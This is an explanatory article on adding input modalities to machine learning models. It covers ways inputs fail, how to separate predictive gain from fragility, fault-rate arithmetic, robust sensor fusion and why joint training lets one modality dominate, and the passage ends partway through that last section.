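# Adding input modalities to a learned model: predictive gain, exposure to bad data, and how to weigh them

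## What counts as adding a modality, and how can an input be imperfect?

Multimodal machine learning models take more than one kind of input, such as pictures and text, a laser scan and a camera view of the same road, or blood tests and an X-ray. Engineers add another input because it can hold information that the first one lacks. But any added input can also go wrong, and a model that has learned to rely on two inputs may do badly when one of them does, sometimes worse than a simpler model trained on only one.

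A speech recogniser, for example, turns sound into text. With a camera on the speaker's face, it can also use lip movements, which noise does not affect. Video helps more when the sound is noisy. In *MMS-LLaMA* (2025), which describes a recogniser built on a large language model, adding video cut the word error rate (wrong, missing and extra words, divided by the number of words spoken) from 13.54% to 7.44% when the noise was louder than the speech, and from 1.10% to 0.91% in clean sound. But the video can be missing because the speaker moves off screen, switches the camera off or disappears behind an object. *On Robustness to Missing Video for Audiovisual Speech Recognition* (Chang, Braga and colleagues, 2023) lists all three as everyday events in online meetings.

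A modality, such as sound or video, is any one form in which a signal can appear or be perceived, according to *MULTIBENCH* (Liang, Lyu and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark covering 15 datasets. The boundary is loose in practice, since the benchmark's finance datasets treat each company's share price history as a separate modality, up to 100 of them. *What is Multimodality?* (Parcalabescu, Trost and Frank, 2021) argues that what counts as a modality depends on the task, and *Fusion or Confusion?* (Rheude, Eils and Wild, 2025) calls the line between a modality and a group of features "largely semantic". This looseness does little harm for questions of reliability, where the important point is whether the new input comes through its own channel, with its own ways of failing. For example, two blood panels from one mislabelled tube are both wrong, even if they are counted as separate modalities.

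A single-modality baseline is a model trained, tuned and tested on one modality alone. For the recogniser with a camera, the natural baseline is the same architecture trained on only the sound from the same clips. In *Improving Audiovisual Speech Recognition through Synthetic Visual Data Augmentation*, Buitrago, Gálvez and Hernando (2026) build an audio-visual, an audio-only and a video-only model from each training set, and the models differ only in the available input. Tuning matters too. Of the recent multimodal methods that Rheude and colleagues surveyed, 82% came with single-modality baselines, but those baselines had not had the same tuning as the new method. When they re-implemented 19 methods and tuned everything under one protocol, the multimodal methods did not reliably beat the best single modality.

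Fusion is the step at which a model combines its modalities. Early fusion joins the raw or lightly processed inputs before they enter the main model. Intermediate fusion passes each modality through its own encoder, a network that turns a signal into a list of numbers, and joins the results inside the model. Late fusion makes a separate prediction from each modality and combines the predictions, for instance by averaging or voting. These definitions are from *Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness* (2026), a study of cancer models, but usage varies between papers. Joining the encoders' outputs is "intermediate" there, "late" in Liang and colleagues' benchmark and "early" in *What Improves Multimodal Misinformation Detection?* (2026). The difference matters because the design affects how far a fault in one input spreads.

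### Ways an input can fail

An input can be **missing entirely**. *CyIN* (2026) lists sensor failure, hardware faults, privacy limits, environmental disturbances and transmission problems as causes. People can also cause gaps, as when Alzheimer's patients refuse a costly brain scan or an uncomfortable spinal fluid test (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, *Multimodal Fusion on Low-quality Data*, 2024). The model still requires a value for the missing input, so engineers fill it with zeros or some other placeholder.

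A missing input is simple to detect because nothing arrives. In Chang and colleagues' recogniser, a separate face tracker supplies the mouth images, so the model receives a clear sign of which frames are absent. This information is easy to lose, though. If an engineer scales each laboratory measurement to an average of zero and then fills empty slots with zeros, a missing value looks the same as an average one unless a flag marks it as missing.

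**Missing in part.** Some video frames arrive and others do not. A gap is as easy to detect as a total loss, but its effect depends on how the missing frames are distributed. Chang and colleagues trained on 100,000 hours of YouTube video and tested with babble noise as loud as the speech. Their standard recogniser had a word error rate of 24.96% with full video, 25.90% with every second frame missing, and 35.51% with no video. Losing frames in one continuous stretch hurt more than losing the same number scattered throughout, presumably because scattered losses still leave a partial view of each word.

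A **noisy** input has lost detail or has something else laid over it, such as hiss on a recording or grain in a dark photograph. A system can often measure noise from that input alone. For example, *Assessing True Generalisability of Audio-Visual Speech Recognisers* (Lin, Petridis and colleagues, 2026) estimates the ratio of speech to noise in each clip with a standard algorithm. Such measurements are a matter of degree, so somebody has to choose a threshold, and they may track the wrong thing. *When AVSR Meets Video Conferencing* (Huang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) examines why recognition fails on video calls and finds that the shift in the audio comes mainly from the speech enhancement that calling software applies. A measure of background noise could show an improvement on those calls even though recognition fails.

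Inputs can be **misaligned** in time or space. Sound can run ahead of the picture, or an object can appear in slightly different places in an ordinary photograph and the matching thermal image. Each input can look perfect by itself, so finding the fault requires comparing the two. People notice only when sound leads the picture by more than 45 milliseconds or trails it by more than 125, according to *An Overview of Deep-Learning-Based Audio-Visual Speech Enhancement and Separation* (2020). Software needs a trained model to make the comparison. *On the Audio-visual Synchronization for Lip-to-Speech Synthesis* (2023) uses SyncNet, which resolves offsets to 40 milliseconds (one video frame), and finds that some clips in standard research datasets are a frame out of sync.

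How much a time shift between sound and video matters depends on the model. In *Deep Audio-Visual Speech Recognition* (2018), a recogniser that attended to sound and video separately almost fully recovered after one more pass through training data with random shifts, while one that concatenated the two encodings still performed poorly after several passes.

**An input can contradict the others** because it is wrong, even if it is complete, clean and on time. For example, a caption may belong to another picture, or laboratory results to another patient. This fault is the hardest to catch because finding it requires judging the content. With only two inputs, knowing that they disagree does not settle which one to believe.

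Wen, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Speaks for Sound*, tested how well models that accept both video and sound handle several of these faults. They took clips of falls, crashes and breakages and silenced the audio, shifted it in time or replaced it with audio from another clip. They then asked six models questions that could be answered by interpreting the audio correctly. On swapped audio, the best model, Qwen3-Omni, was right 37.3% of the time, but it scored only 1.4% on shifted audio and 0% on silent clips. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 13.4% on silent clips. In most of the errors, the models described the sound that the picture would lead one to expect. The study dates from May 2026, and later models may do better.

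A few lines of code that measure loudness would have caught every case of silence. Faults that are this easy to detect can still get past a large model, so engineers have good reason to run simple checks on the input first instead of relying on the model to catch them.

### Three scores, and why two are not enough

To judge whether an extra input was worth having, an evaluator needs three numbers:

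- $M$, the score of the multimodal model with all its inputs in order;
- $S$, the score of the single-modality baseline;
- $M'$, the score of the multimodal model with one input bad.

Many papers report only the first and the last. Their difference, when the bad input is simply absent, is the missing-modality gap. For scores where higher is better, it splits into two parts:

$$M - M' = (M - S) + (S - M')$$

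The first part, $M - S$, is the predictive gain from the extra input. The second, $S - M'$, is how far the multimodal model falls below the simpler model when that input is missing. *Do More Modalities Always Help?* (Sui, Tan and colleagues, 2026) defines the gap and the second part separately, and calls the second part the unimodal robustness gap. Only the second part is a loss compared with never having added the input, and the gap alone doesn't show how large each part is.

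Two of Chang and colleagues' speech recognisers illustrate this. They have the same architecture and were tested with the loudest noise in the study. The researchers trained the second with modality dropout, which removes the whole sound track or the whole video from random training examples. The figures are word error rates in per cent, so lower is better and the order of subtraction is reversed.

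| | Ordinary training | With modality dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Video present | 24.96 | 23.64 |
| Audio-only baseline | 33.54 | 33.54 |
| Video removed | 35.51 | 33.55 |
| Missing-modality gap | 10.55 | 9.91 |
| of which predictive gain | 8.58 | 9.90 |
| of which shortfall against the baseline | 1.97 | 0.01 |

Without video, the first recogniser is worse than a model trained on sound alone by about two words in a hundred, while the second is not measurably worse than that baseline. Both look fragile if judged by the gap, which is nearly the same for the two, but the second recogniser's gap is large because video is useful to it. The first recogniser's pattern is common. Sui and colleagues compared the three scores in 27 combinations of model and dataset, using text with images and then taking the images away. In 26 of them, the multimodal model did best with both inputs and worst without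 images, with the text-only model in between.

A small gap can also mislead. *Dr. SHAP-AV* (2026) reports that six recent recognisers make hardly any more errors in clean sound when their video is missing. This is more likely because the video was contributing very little than because the recognisers are robust.

Leaving out $M'$ instead hides the fall. Chang and colleagues list a 2019 recogniser whose error rate was 26.2% with video, against 35.8% for its audio-only version, so adding video looks like a clear success. But when the video was missing, the audio-visual recogniser's error rate was 71.8%. This is catastrophic fusion, in which a combined system does worse than one of its parts would alone.

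The gain $M - S$ can also vary with the test set, even for the same model. Lin and colleagues built a new set of clips to match the field's standard test set in speakers' age, head pose, noise and several other respects. Video slightly helped the recogniser Llama-AVSR on the standard set. On the new clips, adding video raised its error rate from 15.3% to 16.5%, and that of another system, Whisper-Flamingo, from 16.6% to 18.6%, although nobody had tampered with the video. Video lowered the error rate of a third system, Auto-AVSR, from 16.4% to 14.0%, but its training data came from the same pool of YouTube videos as the new clips, which may account for some of the improvement.

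$M'$ is a family of scores, one for each combination of input and fault. A model that copes with a dark screen may do badly when the picture is half a second late. The tests also have to include faults in the input that the baseline depends on. If an evaluation only degrades the camera input, it measures the harm a camera can do but not how much it helps a recogniser in a loud room, which is the reason most people would install one.

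### Counting faults

Suppose each input is faulty in 5% of cases, independently of the others. With $k$ inputs, the chance that at least one is faulty is $1 - 0.95^k$, and the chance that all are faulty is $0.05^k$.

| Inputs | At least one faulty | All faulty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 9.75% | 0.25% (1 in 400) |
| 3 | 14.3% | 0.0125% (1 in 8,000) |
| 5 | 22.6% | about 1 in 3.2 million |

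Adding inputs increases both exposure and redundancy. With five inputs, at least one is faulty in more than a fifth of cases, but all five are almost never faulty at once. Which column matters depends on the model. If any single fault ruins the output, the five-input system fails more than four times as often as a system with one input. If one good input is enough for a correct answer, it practically never fails. Real models lie somewhere in between, and the third score shows roughly where. With five inputs, exactly one is faulty in 20.4% of cases, which is nine tenths of all the cases with any fault, so single-source corruption, where one modality is bad and the rest are clean, deserves most of the testing.

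Independence is the generous assumption here. Take a car with a camera and a lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances. Say that fog blinds both in 2% of cases, and that unrelated faults bring each sensor's total back up to 5%. The chance that at least one is faulty falls a little, from 9.75% to 7.9%, because the faults now overlap. The chance of losing both rises from 0.25% to 2.1%, about eight times as much. Extra sensors do not help with this if fog blinds them too: with five, the chance of losing everything is still 2%, where independence promised one in 3.2 million. (These are invented rates, and real fog degrades sensors by degrees, but any shared cause sets a floor of this sort.)

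Liang and colleagues' benchmark therefore tests faults that affect one modality separately from faults that affect several together. Video calls can cause the second kind, because the software compresses and processes both sound and picture. Huang and colleagues measured this by sending a standard set of test clips through three calling platforms. The error rate of one recogniser, mWhisper-Flamingo, using sound alone, rose from 0.68% to between 10.38% and 19.55%, depending on the platform. With video, it was between 9.22% and 18.53%, so the camera removed only 5% to 11% of the errors on each platform. In *MMS-LLaMA*, where the noise affected only the sound, video removed 45%. The recognisers and the type of damage differ, so the comparison is rough, but the difference is in the direction the arithmetic predicts. This is also why adding a camera to a microphone usually helps more than adding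 a second microphone in the same loud room.

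## If more information cannot hurt an ideal predictor, why can it hurt a real one?

In theory, an extra input never makes the best possible prediction worse. The usual statement of this uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If $Y$ is the thing to predict and $X_1$ and $X_2$ are two inputs, then

$$I(Y; X_1, X_2) = I(Y; X_1) + I(Y; X_2 \mid X_1) \ge I(Y; X_1)$$

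$I(Y; X_2 \mid X_1)$ is the information about $Y$ that the second input adds to the first. It is zero if $X_2$ only repeats $X_1$ or has nothing to do with $Y$, but it is never negative. Kim and Ghosh (2019), in *On Single Source Robustness in Deep Fusion Models*, give this inequality as one of two reasons for fusing several sources. The other is that sources that share information can make up for each other's faults.

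The inequality holds even when the second input is broken. If a camera produces pure static, the sound and static together contain as much information about the spoken word as the sound does alone. So when a broken camera makes a speech recogniser worse, the information in the sound is still there, but the recogniser is combining its inputs in a way that no longer suits them. Mutual information limits what the best possible rule could achieve, but it doesn't measure how close a particular model comes to that limit.

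### What the ideal predictor has to know

There is a similar guarantee for decisions. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that a person who maximises expected utility never expects to lose by looking at free evidence before choosing. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, gives a short version of the proof. Without the evidence, the person must pick one action to cover every possible result $k$. With it, they can pick a separate action $j$ for each result. They could still pick the same action every time, so the extra freedom can't hurt:

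$$\sum_k \max_j g(k,j) \ge \max_j \sum_k g(k,j)$$

Here $g(k,j)$ is the probability of result $k$ times the expected utility of action $j$ given that result.

Suppose the sound makes it 70% likely that a speaker said "one" and 30% likely that they said "two". If a lip reader is right 80% of the time, an ideal predictor should always follow it, which raises accuracy from 70% to 80%. If the lip reader is right only 60% of the time, its evidence is too weak to outweigh the sound. The predictor should then ignore it, and accuracy stays at 70%, no worse than with the sound alone.

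Now suppose dirt on the lens reduces the good lip reader to guessing, but the recogniser still treats it as 80% reliable. The recogniser keeps following the lip reader and gets only 50% of the words right, 20 percentage points fewer than with sound alone, though it still estimates its accuracy at 80%.

Good's theorem is about this kind of calculated gain. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the distinction between calculated and actual gains to a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson, which gives two arguments for preferring more evidence. The first shows that a bettor with more evidence actually gains at least as much as one with less, but only if the bettor's probabilities equal the real frequencies of events. The second drops this condition but shows only that the bettor expects to gain at least as much.

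Trained models break the conditions of the ideal case in three ways:

- **Known reliability.** The ideal predictor knows how trustworthy each input is at this moment. Most models learn one average level of trust during training and keep it.
- **Unlimited data.** The ideal predictor already has the right probabilities, while a model has to estimate them from a limited number of examples.
- **The same conditions in training and use.** A model's estimates describe the data it trained on. If a camera gets dirty a year later, they are out of date.

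Skyrms lists other conditions, including that observing something must not change it. In his counterexample, from an Abbott and Costello film, Costello makes sure a match is dry by lighting it.

Huang, Du and colleagues (2021) prove a similar result for trained models, under conditions much like these, in *What Makes Multi-modal Learning Better than Single (Provably)*. They show that, for models that encode all their inputs into one shared representation and predict from it, training on more modalities gives a lower expected error on new cases than training on a subset of them. They assume that the model can represent the true relationship, that the larger model could imitate the smaller one by ignoring an input, and that training finds the best fit to the data. The sample must also be large, because the result includes a penalty for complexity that shrinks only with the square root of the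 number of examples. New cases must come from the same distribution as the training examples, so the proof does not apply to an input that deteriorates after training.

### Two sensors and a fixed average

A small example shows how much error a fixed level of trust can add. Sensors A and B measure the same quantity. Both are right on average, their errors are independent, and each has an error variance of 1. Averaging the two readings with equal weights gives an expected squared error of 0.5, half that of either sensor alone.

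Suppose that B then deteriorates and its variance becomes $v$, but the weights stay at one half each. The error is now

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2 \cdot 1 + \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2 \cdot v = \frac{1+v}{4}$$

This passes 1, the error of sensor A alone, once $v$ exceeds 3. From then on it would be better to unplug B.

A system that knew $v$ could do better by weighting each sensor in inverse proportion to its variance. Its error would then be $v/(1+v)$, which is below 1 however bad B becomes. This is a simple example of the ideal predictor's guarantee. As B gets worse, its weight approaches zero and the system's estimate approaches sensor A's reading.

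Suppose instead that B was the better sensor in training, with a variance of 0.25. The best weights were then 0.8 for B and 0.2 for A, which gave an error of 0.2. If those weights stay fixed and B's variance changes to $v$, the error is $0.04 + 0.64v$. This exceeds 1, the error from using A alone, when $v$ is greater than 1.5.

| B's variance in use | Fixed weights, equal | Fixed weights, 0.8 on B | Re-weighted | Sensor A alone |
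|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.96 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 10 | 2.75 | 6.44 | 0.91 | 1 |
| 100 | 25.25 | 64.04 | 0.99 | 1 |

The damage from a bad input grows with the square of its weight, and training gives the largest weight to the input that was most accurate at the time, so error rises most when that input fails. With weights of 0.8 on B and 0.2 on A, raising B's variance to 10 gives an error of 6.44, while the same fault in A gives only 0.56. If B's variance in training was $v_0$ and the weights were optimal for it, the combination becomes worse than A alone once B's variance exceeds $1 + 2v_0$. This threshold is lower when B was more accurate in training, but a more accurate B also has to degrade by a larger factor to reach it. B has to become six times as noisy to reach the threshold of 1.5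 in this example, but only three times as noisy to reach 3 in the example with equal sensors.

The same fixed average can also reduce the harm from a faulty sensor. If A is the sensor whose variance rises to 10, the equal average has an error of 2.75, while A alone would have an error of 10. A fixed average passes on only a fraction of the damage from any one fault, but it does so every time a fault occurs.

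The example also assumes the errors are independent. Suppose instead that B's errors are typically twice the size of A's, and that a shared cause gives their errors a correlation of 0.5. The best weight for B is then zero, so even a system that has the exact error statistics for both sensors gains nothing from adding B. An equal average has a mean squared error of 1.75, against 1 for A alone.

Shared disturbances also cause problems in representation learning. *When to Align, When to Predict* (Van Assel, Regev and colleagues, 2026) studies two common ways of training encoders on paired data. Alignment pulls the encodings of a matching pair together, and cross-modal prediction reconstructs one modality from the other. Both tend to pick up whatever the modalities have in common, useful or not. In the paper's linear model, alignment fully recovers the useful signal only if the signal is more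 strongly correlated across the two modalities than any nuisance is. When the signal and the noise specific to each modality have the same variance in both modalities, the signal's correlation is 0.5, so a nuisance with a correlation of 0.6 is enough to prevent full recovery. In tests on real data from astronomy and single-cell biology, the paper reports cases in which neither method fully recovered the signal. It also gives a procedure for detecting, from a small labelled sample, when neither method can improve on the stronger modality alone.

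### Catastrophic fusion

Re-weighting requires an estimate of how noisy each input currently is. One way to estimate this is to compare the input with what a clean signal should look like. Movellan and Mineiro (1998) used this idea in *Robust Sensor Fusion* to explain catastrophic fusion and prevent most of it.

They start with a made-up task. A speaker says one of two equally likely words, and an audio and a video channel each deliver a list of $N$ measurements. Each word has a prototype in each channel, which is the list that a noiseless recording would produce. What arrives is the prototype plus Gaussian noise, the familiar bell-curve kind. Let $d_a$ and $d_v$ be the distances from the audio and video measurements to a word's prototypes, and $\sigma_a$ and $\sigma_v$ the noise levels that the system assumes. The standard Bayesian rule picks the word with the smallest value of

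$$\frac{d_a^2}{\sigma_a^2} + \frac{d_v^2}{\sigma_v^2}$$

*Bayesian Robustification for Audio Visual Fusion*, a shorter paper by Movellan and Mineiro on the same work, points out that no other rule makes fewer errors. But this holds only if the models of both channels are correct and the noise in the two channels is independent.

The trouble comes from squaring the distances. Suppose each channel has a single measurement, with prototypes at 0 for word one and 1 for word two, and an assumed noise level of 1. A video reading of $x$ then favours word two by $x^2 - (x-1)^2 = 2x - 1$, so the video has more influence the further its reading is from both prototypes. A perfect reading of 1 counts for 1. A reading of 10 almost certainly means the camera is faulty, yet it counts for 19. A perfect audio reading of word one counts for only 1 in the other direction, so the combined score still favours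 word two by 18.

Movellan and Mineiro call their alternative the robustified rule. It treats the noise level in each channel as unknown and estimates it afresh for every candidate word. The steps are:

1. Take a candidate word and measure the distance $d$ from the incoming signal to its prototype.
2. Find the noise level that would best explain this distance if the word were correct, which is $\sigma = d/\sqrt{N}$.
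3. Put that value into the Gaussian log-likelihood, $-N\log\sigma - d^2/(2\sigma^2)$. The second term becomes the constant $-N/2$ and drops out of the comparison, which leaves only the logarithm of the distance.
4. Do this for both channels, and pick the word with the smallest value of $N_a \log d_a^2 + N_v \log d_v^2$, where $N_a$ and $N_v$ are the numbers of measurements in the two channels.

A large distance now suggests high noise rather than strong evidence. The two rules compare as follows in the example with one measurement.

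| Video reading | Evidence for word two, standard rule | Evidence for word two, robustified rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 4.4 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 19 | 0.21 |
| 100 | 199 | 0.02 |

At a great distance, both words fit about equally badly, so the video barely affects the choice. But the first row shows a weakness. With one measurement, a reading that happens to land close to a prototype looks nearly free of noise and gets far too much weight. This is much less likely with a hundred measurements.

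Movellan and Mineiro then simulated the task with 2 measurements per channel and again with 100. They added an offset in a random direction to the video, varied its size from 0 to 5, and estimated accuracy at each size from 10,000 random samples. Under the standard rule, strong contamination reduced accuracy below the best achievable with audio alone. The robustified rule's accuracy never fell below that level with 100 measurements. With 2, the rule was still clearly more robust than the standard one, but it protected only partially against contamination.

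Their test on real speech used 96 recordings of 12 students saying the digits "one" to "four". Each channel had its own hidden Markov model for every digit, a standard statistical model of sequences at the time. The models trained on clean recordings and faced a new speaker in each test. The researchers mixed the sound with noise from the inside of a car on a busy highway, covered part or all of the picture with a grey patch, and tried every combination. These are some of the accuracies, in per cent (at 0 dB the noise is as loud as the speech):

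| Sound | Fusion rule | No video channel | Clean video | Video 40% covered | Video fully covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Standard | 95.83 | 98.95 | 81.25 | 61.46 |
| Clean | Robustified | 95.83 | 97.92 | 93.75 | 93.75 |
| Noise at 0 dB | Standard | 79.16 | 93.75 | 67.20 | 51.04 |
| Noise at 0 dB | Robustified | 80.20 | 90.62 | 83.30 | 78.12 |

With clean sound, the standard rule gained about three points from good video and lost 34 when a patch covered the picture. The robustified rule lost two points with the patch, a loss that was not statistically significant. When both inputs were clean, it did worse than the standard rule by a single word across 96 recordings. In noisy sound, it kept most of the benefit of good video, gaining about 10 points compared with about 15 for the standard rule.

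The standard system had already multiplied the video's score by 0.18, the weight that had worked best for this database. This did not prevent the failure, because a score that can grow without limit can still do so after being multiplied by a small weight.

Statisticians know this as the problem of outliers. If two sensors with an assumed error variance of 1 read 0 and 20, the Gaussian rule gives an estimate of 10, which is ten standard deviations from either reading. The variance of that estimate is 0.5, the same as if the readings had agreed. *Bayesian Robustness to Outliers in Linear Regression and Ratio Estimation* (2016) warns of such compromises, which no source of information supports. Its remedy, developed further in *Simple proof of robustness for Bayesian heavy-tailed linear regression models* (2025), is to assume heavy-tailed errors, so that very large errors are rare but not practically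 impossible. The robustified rule is of this kind, because it makes the likelihood of a word fall as a power of the distance, much more slowly than a Gaussian does. With readings of 0 and 20, though, heavy tails leave two separate peaks, and choosing between them requires a third source or prior knowledge.

The robustified rule needs a model with an explicit noise level that it can re-estimate for every input, and an ordinary neural network has none. *Provable Dynamic Fusion for Low-Quality Multimodal Data* (2023) instead has the network learn a reliability weight for each example. The original fault still occurs in modern language model pipelines. *When One Modality Sabotages the Others* (2025) uses the term "modality sabotage" for cases in which one modality's confident but misleading output dominates the combined decision.

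### Shared information helps only if the model spreads its trust

In the two-sensor example, both sensors measured the same thing. Real inputs usually overlap only in part. A camera and a lidar both show where an object is, for instance, but only the camera shows its colour. Kim and Ghosh capture this in a linear model with three hidden components:

$$y = c_1 z_1 + c_2 z_2 + c_3 z_3$$

Source 1 contains $z_1$ and $z_3$, and source 2 contains $z_2$ and $z_3$. A model that predicts $y$ perfectly from clean data must give the private components $z_1$ and $z_2$ their full weights, $c_1$ and $c_2$. It can split the weight on the shared component $z_3$ between the sources in any way, with $g_1$ on source 1 and $g_2$ on source 2, as long as $g_1 + g_2 = c_3$.

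Every split gives zero error on clean data, so clean data cannot show which split is safer. Adding independent noise of variance 1 to everything in source 1 gives an expected squared error of $c_1^2 + g_1^2$, and adding it to source 2 instead gives $c_2^2 + g_2^2$.

If $c_1 = c_2 = 1$ and $c_3 = 4$, most of the useful information is shared. With an equal split, $g_1 = g_2 = 2$, and the error is $1 + 4 = 5$ whichever source fails. If the model takes the shared component entirely from source 1, the error is $1 + 16 = 17$ when source 1 fails and 1 when source 2 fails. The worst-case error is more than three times as large, even though the two models have the same inputs and the same perfect score on clean data.

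The usual textbook solution to this regression chooses the equal split only when the two copies of $z_3$ are equally clean. Suppose the training data contain a little noise, with a variance of 0.01 in source 1's copy and 0.09 in source 2's. Least squares would then put about nine tenths of the shared weight on source 1, and if source 1 later failed, the error would be about 14. This small difference in noise during training hardly affects accuracy, but it removes most of the protection that the overlap could have given.

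Kim and Ghosh show that training with noise on all the sources at once generally does not minimise the worst error from a single fault, even though it is an obvious way to teach the model not to depend on any of them. With noise on both sources, the expected error is $c_1^2 + c_2^2 + g_1^2 + g_2^2$. Only the last two terms depend on how the shared component is split between the sources, and their sum is smallest when $g_1$ and $g_2$ are equal, whatever the private weights are. The worst error from a single fault does depend on the private weights, because a source with a large private component already causes a large error when it fails, and giving it half of the shared component increases that error.

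With $c_1 = c_2$ the two aims happen to agree. They separate if $c_2$ is 3 instead of 1.

| $c_2$ | Shared weight from source 1 / source 2 | Error, source 1 noisy | Error, source 2 noisy | Error, both noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 / 2 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| 1 | 4 / 0 | 17 | 1 | 18 |
| 3 | 2 / 2 | 5 | 13 | 18 |
| 3 | 3 / 1 | 10 | 10 | 20 |

For $c_2 = 3$, training with noise on everything leads to the equal split, which has a worst case of 13. Taking three quarters of the shared weight from source 1 reduces the worst case to 10, the lowest value possible for any split.

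Whether that is an improvement depends on the aim. If both sources fail equally often, the average error after a single fault is 9 with the equal split and 10 with the other, so lowering the worst-case error slightly raises the average. Kim and Ghosh defend focusing on the worst case because nobody should trust a system that one particular kind of fault can reliably fool. This argument is strong if the fault lasts for a whole night's driving or an attacker can choose it, and weaker if faults are brief and random.

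They then turn this analysis into training methods for a car detector. The problem also occurs with more than two sources. *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries* (2022) found that standard fusion models are vulnerable to a deliberately chosen disturbance in one input even when most inputs are clean.

### The cost of learning from limited data

The harm described so far comes from faulty inputs. But even an extra input that works perfectly can make a model worse, because the model has to learn how to use it from a limited number of examples.

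Least-squares regression gives an exact figure for this cost. It fits one weight to each of $d$ features, using $n$ training examples. Even if the features contain everything there is to know, the fitted weights are slightly off because the training targets contain noise, here with variance $\sigma^2$. For Gaussian inputs, this adds an average of

$$\sigma^2 \, \frac{d}{n - d - 1}$$

to the squared error on new cases. Mourtada (2019), in *Exact minimax risk for linear least squares*, shows that Gaussian inputs are almost the easiest case, so the cost for other kinds of data is rarely much lower and can be higher.

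Suppose a model has 10 useful features and 100 examples. Estimating the weights by least squares adds $10/89$, or 0.11, of the noise variance to the expected squared error. An engineer then adds a modality with 30 features unrelated to the target, and the added error rises to $40/59$, or 0.68, of the noise variance. The mutual information has not changed, and an ideal predictor would give all 30 features a weight of zero. Least squares gives them small weights that happen to fit the noise in those 100 examples, and these weights add errors to every later prediction.

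If the new features do carry some signal, it has to be worth more than this cost. Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, give the total error for independent Gaussian features, as long as there are clearly fewer features than examples:

$$(\text{signal in the omitted features} + \sigma^2)\left(1 + \frac{d}{n-d-1}\right)$$

If we set the totals for 10 and 40 features equal, we can find how much signal the 30 new features must contain for the model to break even.

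| Training examples | Estimation cost, 10 features | Estimation cost, 40 features | Signal needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.20 | 2.11 | 1.58 |
| 100 | 0.11 | 0.68 | 0.51 |
| 300 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

With 100 examples, adding an informative, fault-free modality that could explain variance equal to 0.3 times the noise variance would make the model worse. With 1,000 examples, the same modality would clearly improve it. A comparison on a small dataset can therefore lead us to reject an input that would help with more data.

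Modern neural networks often have more parameters than training examples, a case the formula does not cover. Belkin and colleagues show that the error becomes infinite when the number of features is about equal to the number of examples, then falls again as more features are added, a pattern called double descent. Adding features past that point helps when many of them each carry a little signal, but useless features still do harm. For example, a model trained on 100 examples with 10 useful features, whose combined signal is four times the noise variance, has a total error of 1.11 times the noise variance. If 990 useless features are added, the smallest weights that fit the data spread the signal so thinly that the error rises to 4.71 times the noise variance, close to the 5 that results from always predicting the average.

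Regularisation, which penalises large weights, can prevent much of this harm. *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent* (2020) proves that in certain linear settings, ridge regression with the best possible penalty never gets worse as the model grows. This guarantee requires the best penalty, which in practice an engineer has to estimate from the same limited data. Extra information can also hurt Bayesian methods. Grünwald shows in *When Ignorance is Bliss* that in some prediction tasks with small samples, starting from a prior meant to express no opinion leads to worse predictions than ignoring the extra information. This does not contradict Good's theorem, because such a prior need not match the real frequencies.

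The effect is hard to measure in a real system, because a dataset small enough to cause it is also too small to show it clearly. In *When More Modalities Hurt*, Zafar, Nowaczyk and colleagues (2026) classified engine faults in heavy trucks from 885 cases. A model that used the technicians' written complaints was right 65.3% of the time. When it also used sensor readings, more than 80% of which were missing, accuracy was 64.4%. They conclude that the sensors hurt, but accuracy varied by two to three points between the five parts of the data they tested on, so a difference of 0.9 points could easily be chance. Trouble codes from the trucks' own computers, a cleaner input, raised accuracy to 67.9%.

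Zafar and colleagues also report that sensors alone identified 93% of intake and exhaust faults, against 80% for text. The sensors may have held information that the combined model did not use, but the result may also be partly due to the sensor model guessing the most common fault when it was unsure. Intake and exhaust faults made up 41.5% of all cases, and the sensor model was right only 47% of the time overall. A model that guessed this way would produce similar figures.

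## What does training on several inputs do to a neural network?

A combined model can leave useful information in one of its inputs unused, as may have happened with the truck sensors. Joint training, the usual method, makes this more likely because the error of the combined prediction determines how every weight changes, including those in each input's encoder. This rewards an encoder only for what it adds to the others, so no encoder has to work well alone.

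### How one input comes to dominate

In one early study, *What Makes Training Multi-modal Classification Networks Hard?*, Wang, Tran and Feiszli (2019) trained networks to recognise 400 human actions from video frames, sound and optical flow, which maps how each part of the picture moves. Every network trained on more than one of these inputs was less accurate than a network trained on only the best of them.

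| Inputs | Joint network (%) | Best single input (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Frames and sound | 71.4 | 72.6 (frames) |
| Frames and flow | 71.3 | 72.6 (frames) |
| Sound and flow | 58.3 | 62.1 (flow) |
| All three | 70.0 | 72.6 (frames) |

The joint networks almost always did better on the training clips and worse on new ones, so they were overfitting. The sound network also overfitted more than the frames network, so no single training schedule suited both. Common remedies such as dropout and early stopping barely helped. With the best of them, the joint network beat the frames network by only 0.3 points.

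Wang and colleagues then gave each input its own classifier next to the joint one and adjusted how much each counted in training, a method they call Gradient-Blending. Each classifier gets a weight proportional to $G/O^2$, where $G$ is the improvement on held-out clips over a stretch of training and $O$ is the growth in the gap between training and held-out loss over the same stretch. If frames have $G = 0.2$ and $O = 0.1$, and sound has $G = 0.1$ and $O = 0.2$, frames count eight times as much as sound. With this method, frames and sound together reached 75.8%, 3.2 points above frames alone. The sound therefore contained useful information that ordinary joint training had failed to extract.

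One input can dominate even when the joint model outperforms the single-input models. In *Balanced Multimodal Learning via On-the-fly Gradient Modulation*, Peng, Wei and colleagues (2022) trained a joint model on VGGSound, a dataset of video clips chosen for their sounds, and it beat both single-input models. They then froze each of its encoders and trained a new classifier on top. Both encoders performed worse than their counterparts trained alone, and the visual encoder had the larger drop.

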